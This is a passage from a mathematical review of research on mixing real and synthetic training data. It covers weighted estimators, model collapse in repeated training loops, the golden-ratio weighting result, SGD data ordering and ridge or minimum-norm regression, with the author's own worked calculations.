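Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, reached a more favourable result for the same weighted method. Surrogate data here means any data from a cheaper source, such as a generative model or a related dataset. For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian, they derived the error formula above, with c² as the squared distance between the true mean and the surrogate mean. With the best weight, the error is always lower than with real data alone, however far apart the two means are.

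Jain and colleagues use Stein's paradox to explain why even unrelated data can improve an estimate. For a Gaussian mean in three or more dimensions, pulling the sample average towards an arbitrary point by a suitable amount lowers the expected total squared error, because the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. Surrogate data supply that point, so they act like the penalty in ridge regression, and a larger surrogate sample makes the point less noisy.

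The formula for the best weight requires knowing c². A modeller who doesn't know it can try several weights and compare them on held-out real data. Jain and colleagues proved that this works for high-dimensional ridge regression, because their prediction of the test error holds for all weights at once. But the method uses up real data. In their film-review experiment, the validation set alone had 10,000 real reviews.

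They also proposed a scaling law for other models. Let R(n) be the excess error after training on n real points, S(m) the excess error after training on m surrogate points, and S(∞) its limit. The excess error of the weighted fit is then approximately

(1 − w)²S(∞) + [w²R(n)^(1/b) + (1 − w)²(S(m) − S(∞))^(1/b)]^b

where b is the exponent with which the error falls as data are added. For b = 1, this is the linear formula with S(∞) = c². They proved bounds of this form for a Gaussian model with a very large number of parameters and for a form of kernel regression on smooth functions, where b is below 1 and depends on the smoothness and the number of inputs. If surrogate data are unlimited and n is large, the law implies that the best weight lowers the error by a fraction of about b²R(n)/c² (own calculation). The advantage again fades as the real data become sufficient on their own.

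The experiments cover several pairs of datasets:

- Film reviews from IMDB, with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as surrogates.
- CIFAR-10 images, with CIFAR-100, which has no images or classes in common with it.
- Gene data from 3,580 female cancer patients, with data from 3,640 male patients.

Weighted training generally gave better results than training on real data alone, and the scaling law predicted the error well for most combinations. Pooling the data without weights could give worse results as more surrogate data were added.

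In a simulation of ridge regression, surrogate data helped even when their coefficient vector was orthogonal to the true one. This is weak evidence that unrelated data contain useful information. The simulation had 1,000 real points for 500 coefficients and almost no ridge penalty, so the fit to real data alone had an error of about 1.0, no better than always predicting zero. Unlimited surrogate data with the best weight would lower this error to 0.56. A well-chosen ridge penalty would lower it to 0.41 without any surrogate data (own calculation).

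None of the real-world surrogates came from a model trained on the same real data. The theory depends on the assumption that the two samples are independent. If the generator was trained only on real points that the new model also receives, the best weight on its output is zero, as in the Gaussian example with a fixed real sample.

### Fixed and shrinking errors in the synthetic data

The floor p²c² is permanent only if c² does not shrink. When the synthetic data come from the previous model in a loop, c² is that model's test error, which falls as its training set grows. *Strong Model Collapse* also covers this case, and its appendix recovers the result that, under replacement, each least-squares fit adds to c² about σ²d divided by the number of points in the fit. If a single generator was fitted to n′ real points, c² is about σ²d/n′ and the floor becomes p²σ²d/n′. The generator's output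 is then worth at most σ²d/c² = n′ additional real points, and only if the new model has not already been trained on the generator's real points (own calculation).

The multi-step mixing scheme in *Strong Model Collapse* feeds this improvement back into the loop. In each round, a model trains on n real points and m points labelled by the previous model. If the real data are fresh in every round, the one-round formula applies repeatedly, with the error of one round serving as the c² of the next:

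error(t + 1) = σ²d/N + p² × error(t)

Each round multiplies the inherited error by p² and adds a new noise error. The error therefore settles at

(σ²d/N)/(1 − p²)

which falls to zero as N grows with p constant. The table compares this limit with a generator that never improves, for d = 100, σ² = 1 and p = 0.5 (own calculation).

| Total points N | Fixed generator with c² = 0.5 | Loop with fresh real data, limit | Half the points, all real |
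|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.175 | 0.0667 | 0.100 |
| 20,000 | 0.130 | 0.00667 | 0.010 |
| 200,000 | 0.126 | 0.000667 | 0.001 |

The two columns with synthetic data use the same share of it and the same one-round formula. The positive theorems in the earlier sections correspond to the second column because their synthetic data come from previous models in the loop, but those theorems concern fixed or accumulated real data.

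The right assumption depends on where the data come from. If a web crawl contains a lot of text from one old model, a larger dataset cannot reduce the new developer's c². It also cannot reduce errors that do not come from limited samples, such as those from a generator that favours typical outputs or a model family that cannot match the truth. In a loop, each new round would repeat such errors, so the recursion would need an additional constant.

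Error from a bad first generator also takes time to fade. After t rounds, a fraction p^(2t) of the initial error c² remains, so the number of rounds required grows with the logarithm of N/d. With p = 0.5, a quarter of the inherited error survives each round, but with p = 0.99, 98% does. As p approaches 1, the recursion approaches the linear error growth seen under replacement. The paper applies this limit to rapidly accumulating synthetic data, but the recursion holds in that case only if old data are removed from the training set. When old data are kept, as they are under accumulation, the error in linear regression stays bounded even though p tends to 1.

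The paper's experiment on this scheme gave higher error than its formula predicts. By the formula, the loop's limiting error is 1/(1 + p) times the error from one round's n real points alone, or two-thirds of it at p = 0.5. In simulations with five rounds and p = 0.5, the loop's error fell with more real data at the same rate as the real-only error, but was always higher. The paper concludes that the scheme mainly neutralises the synthetic data. A likely explanation for the higher error is that the simulation reused one real dataset, while the recursion assumes new real data in each round. With a fixed real sample and fresh label noise, the limit for equal shares is four-thirds of the real-only error, by the same calculation as for the Gaussian mean. After five rounds, about a thousandth of the initial c² also remains, and this becomes the larger part of the error when N/d is very high (own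 calculations). With fresh data, weights other than the pooling share can lower the error further, as the next section explains.

### Kernel regression with a synthetic generator

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, consider a generator that is itself a function g, which labels inputs in place of the true function f. They idealise the case of unlimited synthetic data by adding a pull towards g to kernel regression. The fitted function h minimises

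w × (average squared error on the n real points) + (1 − w) × ‖h − g‖²

where the norm measures size and roughness together, as in kernel ridge regression. Strictly, unlimited synthetic points would penalise only the average squared difference between h and g, so this version objects more strongly to rough differences.

Written in terms of h − g, the method fits an ordinary kernel ridge regression to the residuals (the real labels minus the generator's predictions) and then adds g back (own observation). If g = 0, this is kernel ridge regression on the real labels. A generator helps if f − g is easier to learn than f, for instance because g already captures f's fine detail.

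Let λ = (1 − w)/w be the ratio of the two weights, which corresponds to m/n under pooling. Suppose that the kernel's eigenvalues, which give the importance of its successive components, fall like j^(−2r). The test error is then at most of order

(D + σ²)/(nλ²) + λ^(2 − 1/(4r)) × D

where D measures the discrepancy between f and g and gives most weight to fine detail. The first term falls as the pull towards g becomes stronger, and the second rises. The bound is therefore U-shaped in λ. If D is zero, the generator is perfect and the strongest pull is best.

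For any fixed λ, the second term is a floor in the bound, as in linear regression. Letting λ shrink with n removes it. The best value is roughly of order n^(−1/4), which makes the bound fall at a rate near 1/√n. This corresponds to about n^(3/4) synthetic points, so their number should grow with the real sample while their share falls towards zero. (The exponents in the printed optimum do not quite follow from the printed bound, apparently because of a sign error, but the difference is small.)

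In linear regression, by contrast, the best number of pooled synthetic points levels off, at 100 in the earlier example (own calculation). The two differ partly because kernel regression needs some penalty even without synthetic data, and the pull towards g is the only penalty here. The kernel result is also an upper bound, so the λ that minimises it may not minimise the true error. In a simulation with r = 2, however, the error was lowest close to the predicted λ.

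A second theorem in *Beyond Real Data* covers more general models. It replaces D with the Wasserstein-2 distance between the real and synthetic distributions and relies on how stable the fit is when a single training example changes. More weight on synthetic data makes the fit more stable but moves it further from the real distribution, which again gives a U-shape. Shidani and colleagues report this pattern for CIFAR-10 and for brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis.

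### Gradient descent and the order of the data

The results so far describe exact solutions of a fitting problem. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) instead analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the coefficients after each example and is the basis for training neural networks. The algorithm uses every point once and halves its step size at regular intervals. As in *Strong Model Collapse*, the real and synthetic sources have the same inputs, but their coefficients differ by a fixed δ.

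If the examples arrive in random order, each one is synthetic with probability p. Consider a direction in which the inputs have variance s, and let g be the expected gap between the fitted and the true coefficient. A step of size γ changes it to

(1 − γs) × g + γs × pδ

The gap therefore moves towards pδ and stays there, which again gives the floor p²c². Li and Zou proved upper and lower bounds for finite samples, both of this order of magnitude. Averaging the coefficients over all steps, a common way to reduce noise, does not remove the floor.

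Training on all the synthetic data first and on the real data afterwards removes the permanent error. At the start of the second stage the gap is close to δ, and each real example then multiplies it by about 1 − γs. As the number of real examples grows, the gap goes to zero, even if the synthetic share of the whole dataset stays the same. This ordering acts like a weight on the synthetic source that shrinks as real data arrive (own interpretation). The effect of the synthetic labels fades most slowly in directions with small s, so a mismatch there lasts longest. Li and Zou restart the step size for the real stage, which makes the gap shrink faster, but the permanent error disappears even without the restart.

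The benefit of the synthetic stage is a better starting point. It does not reduce the error that label noise adds during the real stage. For a one-dimensional example, they derived the exact condition under which the synthetic stage lowers the final error:

δ² + σ²/m < (starting value − true value)²

The left side is the expected squared error after the synthetic stage, and the right side is the squared error without it. More synthetic data can remove the noise term but not δ². The advantage shrinks with every real example, because the real stage multiplies both errors by the same factor. The condition for many dimensions makes the same comparison but includes only the errors that the real stage would leave uncorrected.

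Li and Zou also explain why larger models can suffer more from mixed data. They use q random features, as in the random-projection model, and assume that the mismatch in the j-th direction contributes to c² in proportion to j^(−a), with a > 1. With enough training, the floor is of order

p² × (1 − q^(1 − a))

A small model cannot represent, and so cannot learn, all of the mismatch δ. As q grows, the model fits the real signal better but also reproduces more of the error in the synthetic labels. This second effect is limited. For a = 1.5, the expression in brackets rises from 0.68 at q = 10 to 0.97 at q = 1,000 and cannot rise much further (own calculation).

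In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and up to 50,000 examples, the error levelled off at a value roughly proportional to p² under random order, but kept falling when the synthetic data came first. In the two-stage method, adding more low-quality synthetic data could still do harm if the number of real examples stayed the same. Tests with a small image network on CIFAR-10 and a language model on Wikipedia text showed the same qualitative difference between the two orders. The theorems cover only a single pass over the data, so they do not describe training that repeats examples.

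## Adding fresh real data in every round: Gaussian and generalised linear models (2025 to 2026)

Fresh-data mixing adds new information in every round, so later models can become more accurate than the first one. By contrast, *From Collapse to Improvement* proves that under replacement, larger synthetic samples can bring the expected error as close to the first model's as desired, but never below it.

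In *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse* (2025), He and colleagues calculated how much weight to give the real and the synthetic data. This early version covered Gaussian estimation and linear regression. The version accepted by the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B, adds generalised linear models and a model that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. In all these settings, the long-run error for large samples equals the error from a single real batch multiplied by the same function of w and k.

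### The Gaussian mean with a new real sample in every round

In round t, let A(t) be the average of n new real points and B(t) the average of m points generated by the previous model. The new mean is

mean(t) = wA(t) + (1 − w)B(t), starting from mean(1) = A(1)

The real average A(t) misses the true mean by a sampling error with variance V/n. The synthetic average B(t) inherits the error of the previous model and adds a sampling error of its own, which has variance V/m on average. All these errors are uncorrelated because the real points are new. The expected squared error e(t) therefore follows

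e(t) = (1 − w)² × (e(t − 1) + V/m) + w²V/n, starting from e(1) = V/n

For any positive w, each round shrinks the inherited error, so e(t) settles at the value that the recursion leaves unchanged:

C(w, k) × V/n, where C(w, k) = (w² + (1 − w)²k)/(2w − w²)

In several dimensions, V is the sum of the coordinate variances. The limit goes to zero as n grows with w and k fixed. The loop therefore avoids collapse, which He and colleagues define as statistical inconsistency.

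With n = m = 100 and w = 0.5, the error falls from 0.01V in round 1 to 0.0075V in round 2 and 0.0069V in round 3, then levels off at 0.0067V. When every round reuses the same real sample, the error rises instead and levels off at 0.0133V.

The improvement comes from earlier real data. Substituting the formula for each mean into the next shows that mean(t) is a weighted average of all the real batches collected, plus noise from generating the synthetic points. The current batch has weight w, the one before it w(1 − w), the one before that w(1 − w)², and so on (own derivation). The synthetic data therefore carry information about discarded batches, but this information fades and gets noisier with each round of sampling. He and colleagues also interpret the synthetic data as a penalty that pulls the new estimate towards the previous model.

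### The best constant weight

A standard rule for combining two independent unbiased estimates gives each a weight inversely proportional to its variance. Here the variances are V/n for the real average and e + V/m for the synthetic one, where e is the long-run error. The best weight on the real data is therefore

w = (e + V/m)/(e + V/m + V/n)

and the combined estimate has error wV/n. In the long run, this error is e itself. Putting e = wV/n into the formula for w gives w² = k(1 − w), and hence

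w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

Minimising C(w, k) gives He and colleagues the same weight. When each round has as many synthetic as real points, k = 1 and the equation becomes w² = 1 − w. Its positive solution is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same weight for certain linear models with more parameters than data points.

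At the best weight, C(w*, k) = w*, so the weight on real data equals the error relative to one real batch. Pooling gives real data a weight of k/(k + 1) and has a relative error of (k + 1)/(k + 2), the same limit as in linear regression with fresh real data.

| k (real points per synthetic point) | Best weight, and relative error at that weight | Pooling weight | Relative error under pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
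| 10 | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.091 | 0.524 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.502 |
| Limit as k → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Weighting matters little when real data are plentiful, but a great deal when synthetic data dominate. For small k and w, the relative error is approximately

w/2 + k/(2w)

The w/2 term comes from sampling error in the real batches, and the k/(2w) term from the noise that sampling adds in each round. A smaller w averages over more real batches but also lets more of this noise build up. The two terms are equal at w = √k, which is close to w*. Pooling sets w to about k, so the noise term alone is about one half, however many synthetic points each round uses. With n = 100 and m = 10,000, pooling is as accurate as estimating from about 199 real points, and the best weight is as accurate as estimating from about 1,050 (own calculations).

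Adding synthetic data gives a lower error than using the current real batch alone whenever w is greater than k/(k + 2). The pooling weight always satisfies this condition, so in this model faithfully sampled synthetic data always improve on the current real batch alone, even without weights. Alemohammad and colleagues found the same in their Gaussian simulations with fresh data and unbiased sampling.

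The exact value of w is not critical. For k = 1, any weight between 0.5 and 0.75 gives an error within 8% of the minimum (own calculation). Giving each data point its own weight does not help, since He and colleagues prove that the best weighting treats all points from the same source equally. However, a modeller needs to know which points are real to use any weight other than the pooling weight.

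The best weight also changes over the first few rounds, because the previous model's error is still falling. If the modeller recalculates the weight in every round, the relative errors for k = 1 are 1, 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on, which are ratios of Fibonacci numbers and converge to 0.618. If k stays fixed, no sequence of weights can do better in the long run, because a lower error in one round always allows a lower error in the next (own calculations).

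### The covariance and its minimum weight

To estimate the covariance, He and colleagues calculate an unbiased sample covariance for the real points and another for the synthetic points. They then average the two with weights w and 1 − w, so the expected fitted covariance equals the true one in every round.

The random errors are harder to control than those of the mean because, as under replacement, they multiply. In one dimension, the expected square of the fitted variance carries over from one round to the next with the factor (1 − w)² × (m + 1)/(m − 1). The expected squared error stays finite only if this factor is below 1, which requires

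w > 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1))

The theorem's minimum weight is roughly 1/m (0.00995 for m = 100) and does not depend on the dimension or on n. The pooling weight exceeds this minimum whenever n and m are at least 2 (own calculation), so a modeller could fall below it only by deliberately giving real data very little weight. The condition does not directly limit the share of real data, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum rate of fresh human data.

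Above the minimum weight, the theorem gives an exact error. In one dimension it simplifies to (own simplification)

V² × [2w²/(n − 1) + 2(1 − w)²/(m − 1)]/[1 − (1 − w)²(m + 1)/(m − 1)]

For n = m = 100 and w = 0.618, the error is 0.0125V², compared with 0.0202V² for one real batch. The ratio is 0.620, close to the 0.618 for the mean. As n and m grow, the ratio tends to C(w, k), so the best weight for the covariance tends to w* too. The large-sample formula is inaccurate near the minimum weight. At w = 0.02, the exact error is 0.96V², about twice the formula's value.

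He and colleagues describe an infinite expected error at or below the minimum weight as model collapse. This differs from the collapse of a Gaussian under replacement, where the variance vanishes in almost every run. For any positive w, the new real data keep the fitted variance from vanishing, and its distribution converges over the rounds. At very small weights, this distribution has such a long upper tail that rare runs make the expected squared error infinite (own calculation). A constant weight also does not lead to collapse under the paper's formal definition, because the minimum weight falls below any fixed w once m is large enough.

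### Logistic, Poisson and other generalised linear models

For generalised linear models, each round fits the coefficients by maximising a weighted log-likelihood:

w × (average over the n real points) + (1 − w) × (average over the m synthetic points)

The real data in each round are n new inputs with their true responses. The synthetic data are m inputs drawn from the same distribution, with responses generated from the previous model. In logistic regression, each response is a yes or no drawn with the fitted probability, and in Poisson regression it is a count drawn with the fitted mean. If a logistic model always assigned the more likely answer instead, the next model would overestimate how predictable the outcome is.

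As in Dey and Donoho's theorem on accumulation, the input distribution is known, the real responses follow the assumed model exactly, and the log-likelihood is smooth near the true coefficients. There are three further assumptions:

- The inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- Only the true coefficients maximise the expected log-likelihood.
- The data carry information about every coefficient, so the Fisher information matrix I is invertible.

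He and colleagues verify that linear, logistic and Poisson regression meet the technical conditions. For any model that meets them, the long-run expected squared error for large samples is again C(w, k) times the error from one real batch.

The constant is the same because, in large samples, maximum likelihood behaves like an average. Its error has covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the information in one observation. The weighted fit approximately follows

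β(t) − β = w × a(t) + (1 − w) × [β(t − 1) − β + b(t)]

where a(t) is the sampling error from the real data, with covariance I⁻¹/n, and b(t) is the sampling error from the synthetic data, with covariance I⁻¹/m. This is the update for the Gaussian mean with I⁻¹ in place of V. The choice of model changes I, but I cancels when the error is compared with that of one real batch.

Consider two models without inputs, each with 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points per round. In the first, a yes-or-no outcome has probability 0.2. The squared error in estimating its log-odds from one real batch is about 0.00625, and the loop lowers it to 0.00386 at the best weight. In the second, a Poisson outcome has mean 5, and the loop lowers the squared error for the logarithm of the mean from 0.0002 to 0.000124. Both reductions are 38% (own calculations).

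He and colleagues first prove from the conditions above that the weighted estimator has this approximate form (Dey and Donoho assumed a similar expansion). They then calculate the errors as if the rounds were independent, and use Le Cam's contiguity argument to transfer the result to the actual loop.

The theorem also gives the error after a finite number of rounds. Counting the first fit to real data as round 1, the relative error in round t is

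w* + (1 − w*)^(2t − 1) at the best weight, and

(k + 1)/(k + 2) + (1/(k + 2)) × (1/(k + 1))^(2t − 2) under pooling

From round 2 on, pooling always has a higher error than the best weight. For k = 1, the error in round 2 is 0.750 with pooling and 0.674 with the best weight. In round 3, it is 0.688 with pooling and 0.626 with the best weight.

### What the large-sample theorem leaves out

Like Dey and Donoho's theorem, this one gives no guarantee for an unlimited number of rounds at a fixed sample size. For example, for the Gaussian covariance with n = m = 100 and w = 0.005, the large-sample formula predicts a long-run error about 99 times that of one batch, but the exact error is infinite.

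In logistic regression, a small sample may also have no finite maximum likelihood estimate. This happens when the inputs perfectly separate the yes and no answers, because the likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficients grow. The paper's conditions for logistic and Poisson regression exclude infinite estimates by bounding the coefficients, but ordinary maximum likelihood has no such bound. Separation becomes rare in large samples, so the approximation is most doubtful when a batch contains few examples of one outcome.

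Assuming that the input distribution is known is a stronger simplification. The loop replaces only the responses with synthetic data, while a generative model must usually learn the inputs too. He and colleagues suggest fitting a separate model to the inputs in every round. If that model belongs to an exponential family, its parameters follow the same recursion. He and colleagues leave a joint analysis of inputs and responses to future work. Errors in the inputs would change how much information the synthetic points carry about each coefficient, so a single weight might no longer be best for all coefficients (own argument).

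The theorem also excludes systematic errors, and the best weight can make these worse. Suppose that every synthetic batch shifts the estimate by a fixed amount δ, for instance because the generator favours typical outputs. The expected error then approaches

(1 − w)δ/w

At the best weight, the shift is 0.62δ for k = 1, 2.7δ for k = 0.1 and 9.5δ for k = 0.01 (own calculation). Adding real data in every round keeps the shift bounded, but larger samples do not remove it unless δ shrinks. A modeller who suspects such an error should give the real data more weight than w*, particularly when k is small.

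### A model that resamples its data

The nonparametric result covers a single variable with any continuous distribution. The model is the collection of training points, each with a probability, and it generates data by drawing from them at random. In the next round, the m synthetic points share a total probability of 1 − w, and the n new real points share the remaining w.

He and colleagues measure the error with the Cramér–von Mises criterion. For each value x, it compares the model's probability of a result no greater than x with the true probability. It squares the difference and averages it over x drawn from the true distribution. A model with n real points has an expected error of 1/(6n). The long-run error of the loop is exactly

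(1/6) × [w²/n + (1 − w)²/m]/[1 − (1 − w)² × (1 − 1/m)]

For large samples, this is C(w, k)/(6n), so the best weight is again close to w*. The synthetic data lower the error below that of one real batch if w is greater than (n − 1)/(n + 2m − 1), which is almost the same condition as for the Gaussian mean.

As w approaches zero, the long-run error tends to 1/6. Repeated resampling loses points until only copies of one original point remain, so the limit equals the expected error of a model with a single real observation. The error stays finite because it compares cumulative probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Under a definition of collapse that requires infinite error, this loop would therefore not count as collapse, even though it ends with no diversity.

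For n = m = 100, the exact best weight is 0.617. The theorem's formula gives 0.620 because it is the exact best weight for the variance of a one-dimensional Gaussian. The correct formula has the same limit, so the error does not affect the large-sample result (own calculations).

The paper presents this model as a simplified version of a language model, which also assigns probabilities to a finite set of tokens. The theorem assumes a continuous distribution, but the frequency of each token or category follows the same recursion, with p(1 − p) in place of 1/6, where p is its true probability (own derivation). The best weight is therefore the same for token frequencies. However, a language model also generalises between contexts, which this model cannot do because it only stores and resamples data points.

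### Simulations and a test on census data

He and colleagues simulated Gaussian mean and covariance estimation, linear, logistic and Poisson regression, and the resampling model. They used n = 100 real points per round and, for the regressions, four inputs with true coefficients of 1. Over 1,000 rounds of replacement, repeated 1,000 times, the errors of the parametric models kept growing, while the error of the resampling model levelled off at 1/6, as the theorem predicts.

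They then added 100 fresh real points to the 100 synthetic ones in each round and tried weights from about 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.02. (The text gives 200 rounds and 2,000 repetitions, but the figure caption gives 1,000 of each.) The error was lowest near 0.62 in every model, which agrees well with the theory even at a modest sample size. However, the position of the minimum is only a rough test, because weights of 0.60 and 0.64 should give errors only about 0.2% higher (own calculation).

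A third simulation compared the best weight with pooling for values of k from 0.01 to 0.19, or from 10,000 down to about 530 synthetic points per round. The best weight gave lower errors in every model. The paper says that the error falls as k increases, but its formula implies that the error rises when n is fixed. At the best weight, the relative error should rise from 0.095 at k = 0.01 to 0.351 at k = 0.19, because fewer synthetic points carry less information from earlier rounds. Under pooling, it should rise only from 0.50 to 0.54 (own calculation).

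The test on real data used the Adult dataset, which contains census records for 48,842 people, including whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. He and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with five inputs: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. They treated the coefficients from the full dataset as the true values. Each of the 100 rounds used 500 real and 500 synthetic records according to the text, or 1,000 of each according to the figure caption. They also used the resampling model to estimate the distributions of employer type, education and marital status. In every case, the error was lowest at a weight close to 0.618.

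This test goes slightly beyond the theorem, since real incomes need not follow a logistic model exactly. But it compares only weights between 0.2 and 0.8, so it shows where the minimum lies but doesn't test whether the loop does better than other uses of the same records. At 500 real records per round, 100 rounds draw about 50,000, more than the dataset contains, so the batches must overlap. A modeller who kept every batch would have most of the dataset and could use it to come close to the "true" coefficients.

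### The benefit compared with keeping past real data

The 38% reduction for k = 1 is relative to a model trained only on the current real batch. If the model instead trains on all the real data collected so far, the error of the Gaussian mean in round t is V/(tn), which approaches zero as t grows. The table gives the errors relative to V/n (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

| Round | Current real batch only | Pooling, k = 1 | Best weight, k = 1 | Best weight, k = 0.1 | All real data so far |
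|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.668 | 0.618 | 0.329 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.273 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.270 | 0.010 |

Keeping one earlier batch of real data would already give a lower error than the golden ratio weight. Training on two real batches gives a relative error of 0.5, and the training set is the same size as one real and one synthetic batch. For k = 0.1, the loop trains on 11n points per round, and training on four real batches would still give a lower error than the loop.

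He and colleagues acknowledge that keeping all real data would do better, and attribute the remaining error to limited retention. They study a loop that discards old data for two reasons: privacy laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act can limit how long a company may keep personal data, and many developers collect new data continuously. Only the privacy argument explains why a developer would discard the old data. It also requires a rule that limits how long the original records are kept but allows further use of models trained on them, because the synthetic data help by passing on information from deleted records (own argument).

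They add that the framework is most relevant when neither the old data nor sufficiently informative summaries of them are available. In the Gaussian example, the previous model is such a summary. A modeller who knows its fitted mean and the number of rounds can update the mean directly, giving weight 1/t to the new batch and (t − 1)/t to the old mean. This achieves the error V/(tn) and needs no old records or synthetic data. In other generalised linear models, combining the previous coefficients with the new estimate in the same way works about as well when samples are large. Synthetic data are therefore most useful when a developer can sample from the previous model but cannot combine its parameters with new ones (own argument).

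Changing the weight can bring the loop close to the accuracy of full retention. If the modeller plans T rounds in advance and uses enough synthetic data in each, He and colleagues state that a weight chosen for that T gives an error of order

(V/n) × (log T)/T

compared with (V/n)/T when all real data are kept. A weight of (log T)/(2T) achieves this rate. With T = 100, this weight is 0.023, and the relative error after 100 rounds is 0.021 with unlimited synthetic data, about twice the 0.010 from full retention. To keep sampling noise from raising the error by more than a tenth, each round would need nearly 10,000 synthetic points for every real one. With unlimited synthetic data, a weight of 1/t in round t would match full retention exactly and would not require a planned end. If m stays fixed, however, neither approach can push the error below w*V/n in the long run (own calculations).

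Keeping old data removes this limit even if the modeller cannot tell which points are real. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) studies estimating a mean when each round adds new real and synthetic points to a pool that keeps all earlier data. With equal weights, the error falls like 1/t as long as the pool contains more real than synthetic points. The estimate is still less accurate than one from the same real data alone. When the ratio k of real to synthetic points is greater than 1, the error approaches k/(k − 1) times the real-data error V/(tn), which is twice that error at k = 2 (own calculation). The paper also proves that equal weights are not always best. When nearly all later data are synthetic, giving extra weight to the first round's real data lowers the error. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) extends the analysis of such growing pools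 to general distributions and generators.

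## Linear models with more parameters than data points (2025 to 2026)

He et al. derived the golden ratio weight for models with few parameters and many data points. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every training label exactly. The earlier theorems on ordinary least squares do not cover this case, because they require at least as many data points as coefficients and an unbiased fit.

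When d exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the shortest one, which is also the limit of ridge regression as the penalty λ goes to zero. Both methods bias the estimate towards zero, so repeatedly refitting a model to labels it generated can lose signal as well as add noise.

### Shrinkage over several rounds

Take ridge regression with a single coefficient β, inputs with variance 1 and a penalty of λ = 0.25. On average, one fit keeps 1/(1 + λ) = 80% of the true coefficient. Suppose that each round averages fresh real labels, with weight w, and labels from the previous model, with weight 1 − w. The expected coefficient b then follows

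b(t) = 0.8 × [wβ + (1 − w) × b(t − 1)]

and approaches β × w/(w + λ). In the long run, the loop shrinks the coefficient as much as a single fit to real data with the larger penalty λ/w (own calculation, as is the table).

| Share of the coefficient kept, on average | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement (w = 0) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
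| w = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Real labels only (w = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The penalty also shrinks the noise inherited from earlier rounds, so under replacement the variance of the coefficient levels off, here at 1.78σ²/n. The error stays bounded, but the estimated coefficient ends up as noise around zero.

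For a few rounds, test error can fall because losing noise lowers it more than losing signal raises it. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies replacement with minimum-norm fits, new inputs in every round and no fresh noise in the synthetic labels. In its simplest model, the inputs have variance s in one direction and 1 in all others, and β lies along the direction with variance s. Each round keeps a fraction s/(s + d/n − 1) of the signal, but only n/d of the inherited noise. With d = 2n, s = 25 and both σ² and the squared length of β equal to 1, the test error falls from 1.07 in round 1 to 0.62 in round 3, then rises towards 25, the error of always predicting zero (own calculation from the paper's formulas). If all directions have the same variance, signal and noise shrink at the same rate and there is no such dip.

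### Real and synthetic labels on the same inputs

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, ICLR 2026) studies how fresh real labels affect model collapse. Its main scheme uses the same n inputs in every round. Each input receives a new real label and a label from the previous model, both with noise of variance σ². The next model fits a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the real label and 1 − w on the other.

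For minimum-norm interpolation, the long-run test error is the usual bias plus the usual noise error multiplied by C(w, 1), the factor for the Gaussian mean with equal numbers of real and synthetic points. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, it is

|β|² × (1 − n/d) + σ² × n/(d − n) × (w² + (1 − w)²)/(2w − w²)

where |β|² is the squared length of β. Because the inputs never change, only the first fit loses signal (the part of β in directions they do not cover), and the bias depends on neither w nor the number of rounds. Only the noise accumulates, and it follows the same recursion as the error of the Gaussian mean. The best weight is therefore again 0.618. This holds for inputs with unequal variances too, provided that the variances stay between two positive constants as n and d grow in proportion.

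The theorem lets the number of rounds go to infinity before n and d, so it describes loops that run indefinitely at a fixed sample size, which the large-sample theorem for generalised linear models does not cover.

Garg and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with n = 200 and d = 300, 400 or 600, using both uncorrelated and correlated inputs. They ran five rounds of mixing and averaged the results over 100 runs. The simulated errors matched the formula and were lowest near 0.618 in every case.

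The gain from mixing is smaller than the 38% in the Gaussian example because mixing does not reduce the bias. With d = 2n and |β|² = σ² = 1, the error falls by 25%, from 1.50 with the current real labels alone to 1.12 at the best weight. Both errors are higher than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. Averaging all the real labels collected so far would lower the error to 0.50, but no further, because new labels for old inputs provide no information about directions missing from those inputs (own calculations).

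### Ridge regression and the best weight

With a ridge penalty, both parts of the error depend on w. The bias is that of a single ridge fit with penalty λ/w, as in the one-coefficient example. In a direction where the n inputs have variance s, the long-run variance of the coefficient is

(σ²/n) × (w² + (1 − w)²) × s/[(λ + ws) × (λ + (2 − w)s)]

Garg and colleagues add up these contributions with random matrix theory. For inputs with variance 1 in every direction, let κ(z) be the positive solution of κ = z + (d/n) × κ/(1 + κ), and let f(z) = κ(z) − z. The limiting test error is then (own simplification)

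|β|² × κ²/[(1 + κ)² − d/n] + σ² × (w² + (1 − w)²) × [f(λ/w) − f(λ/(2 − w))]/[2λ(1 − w)]

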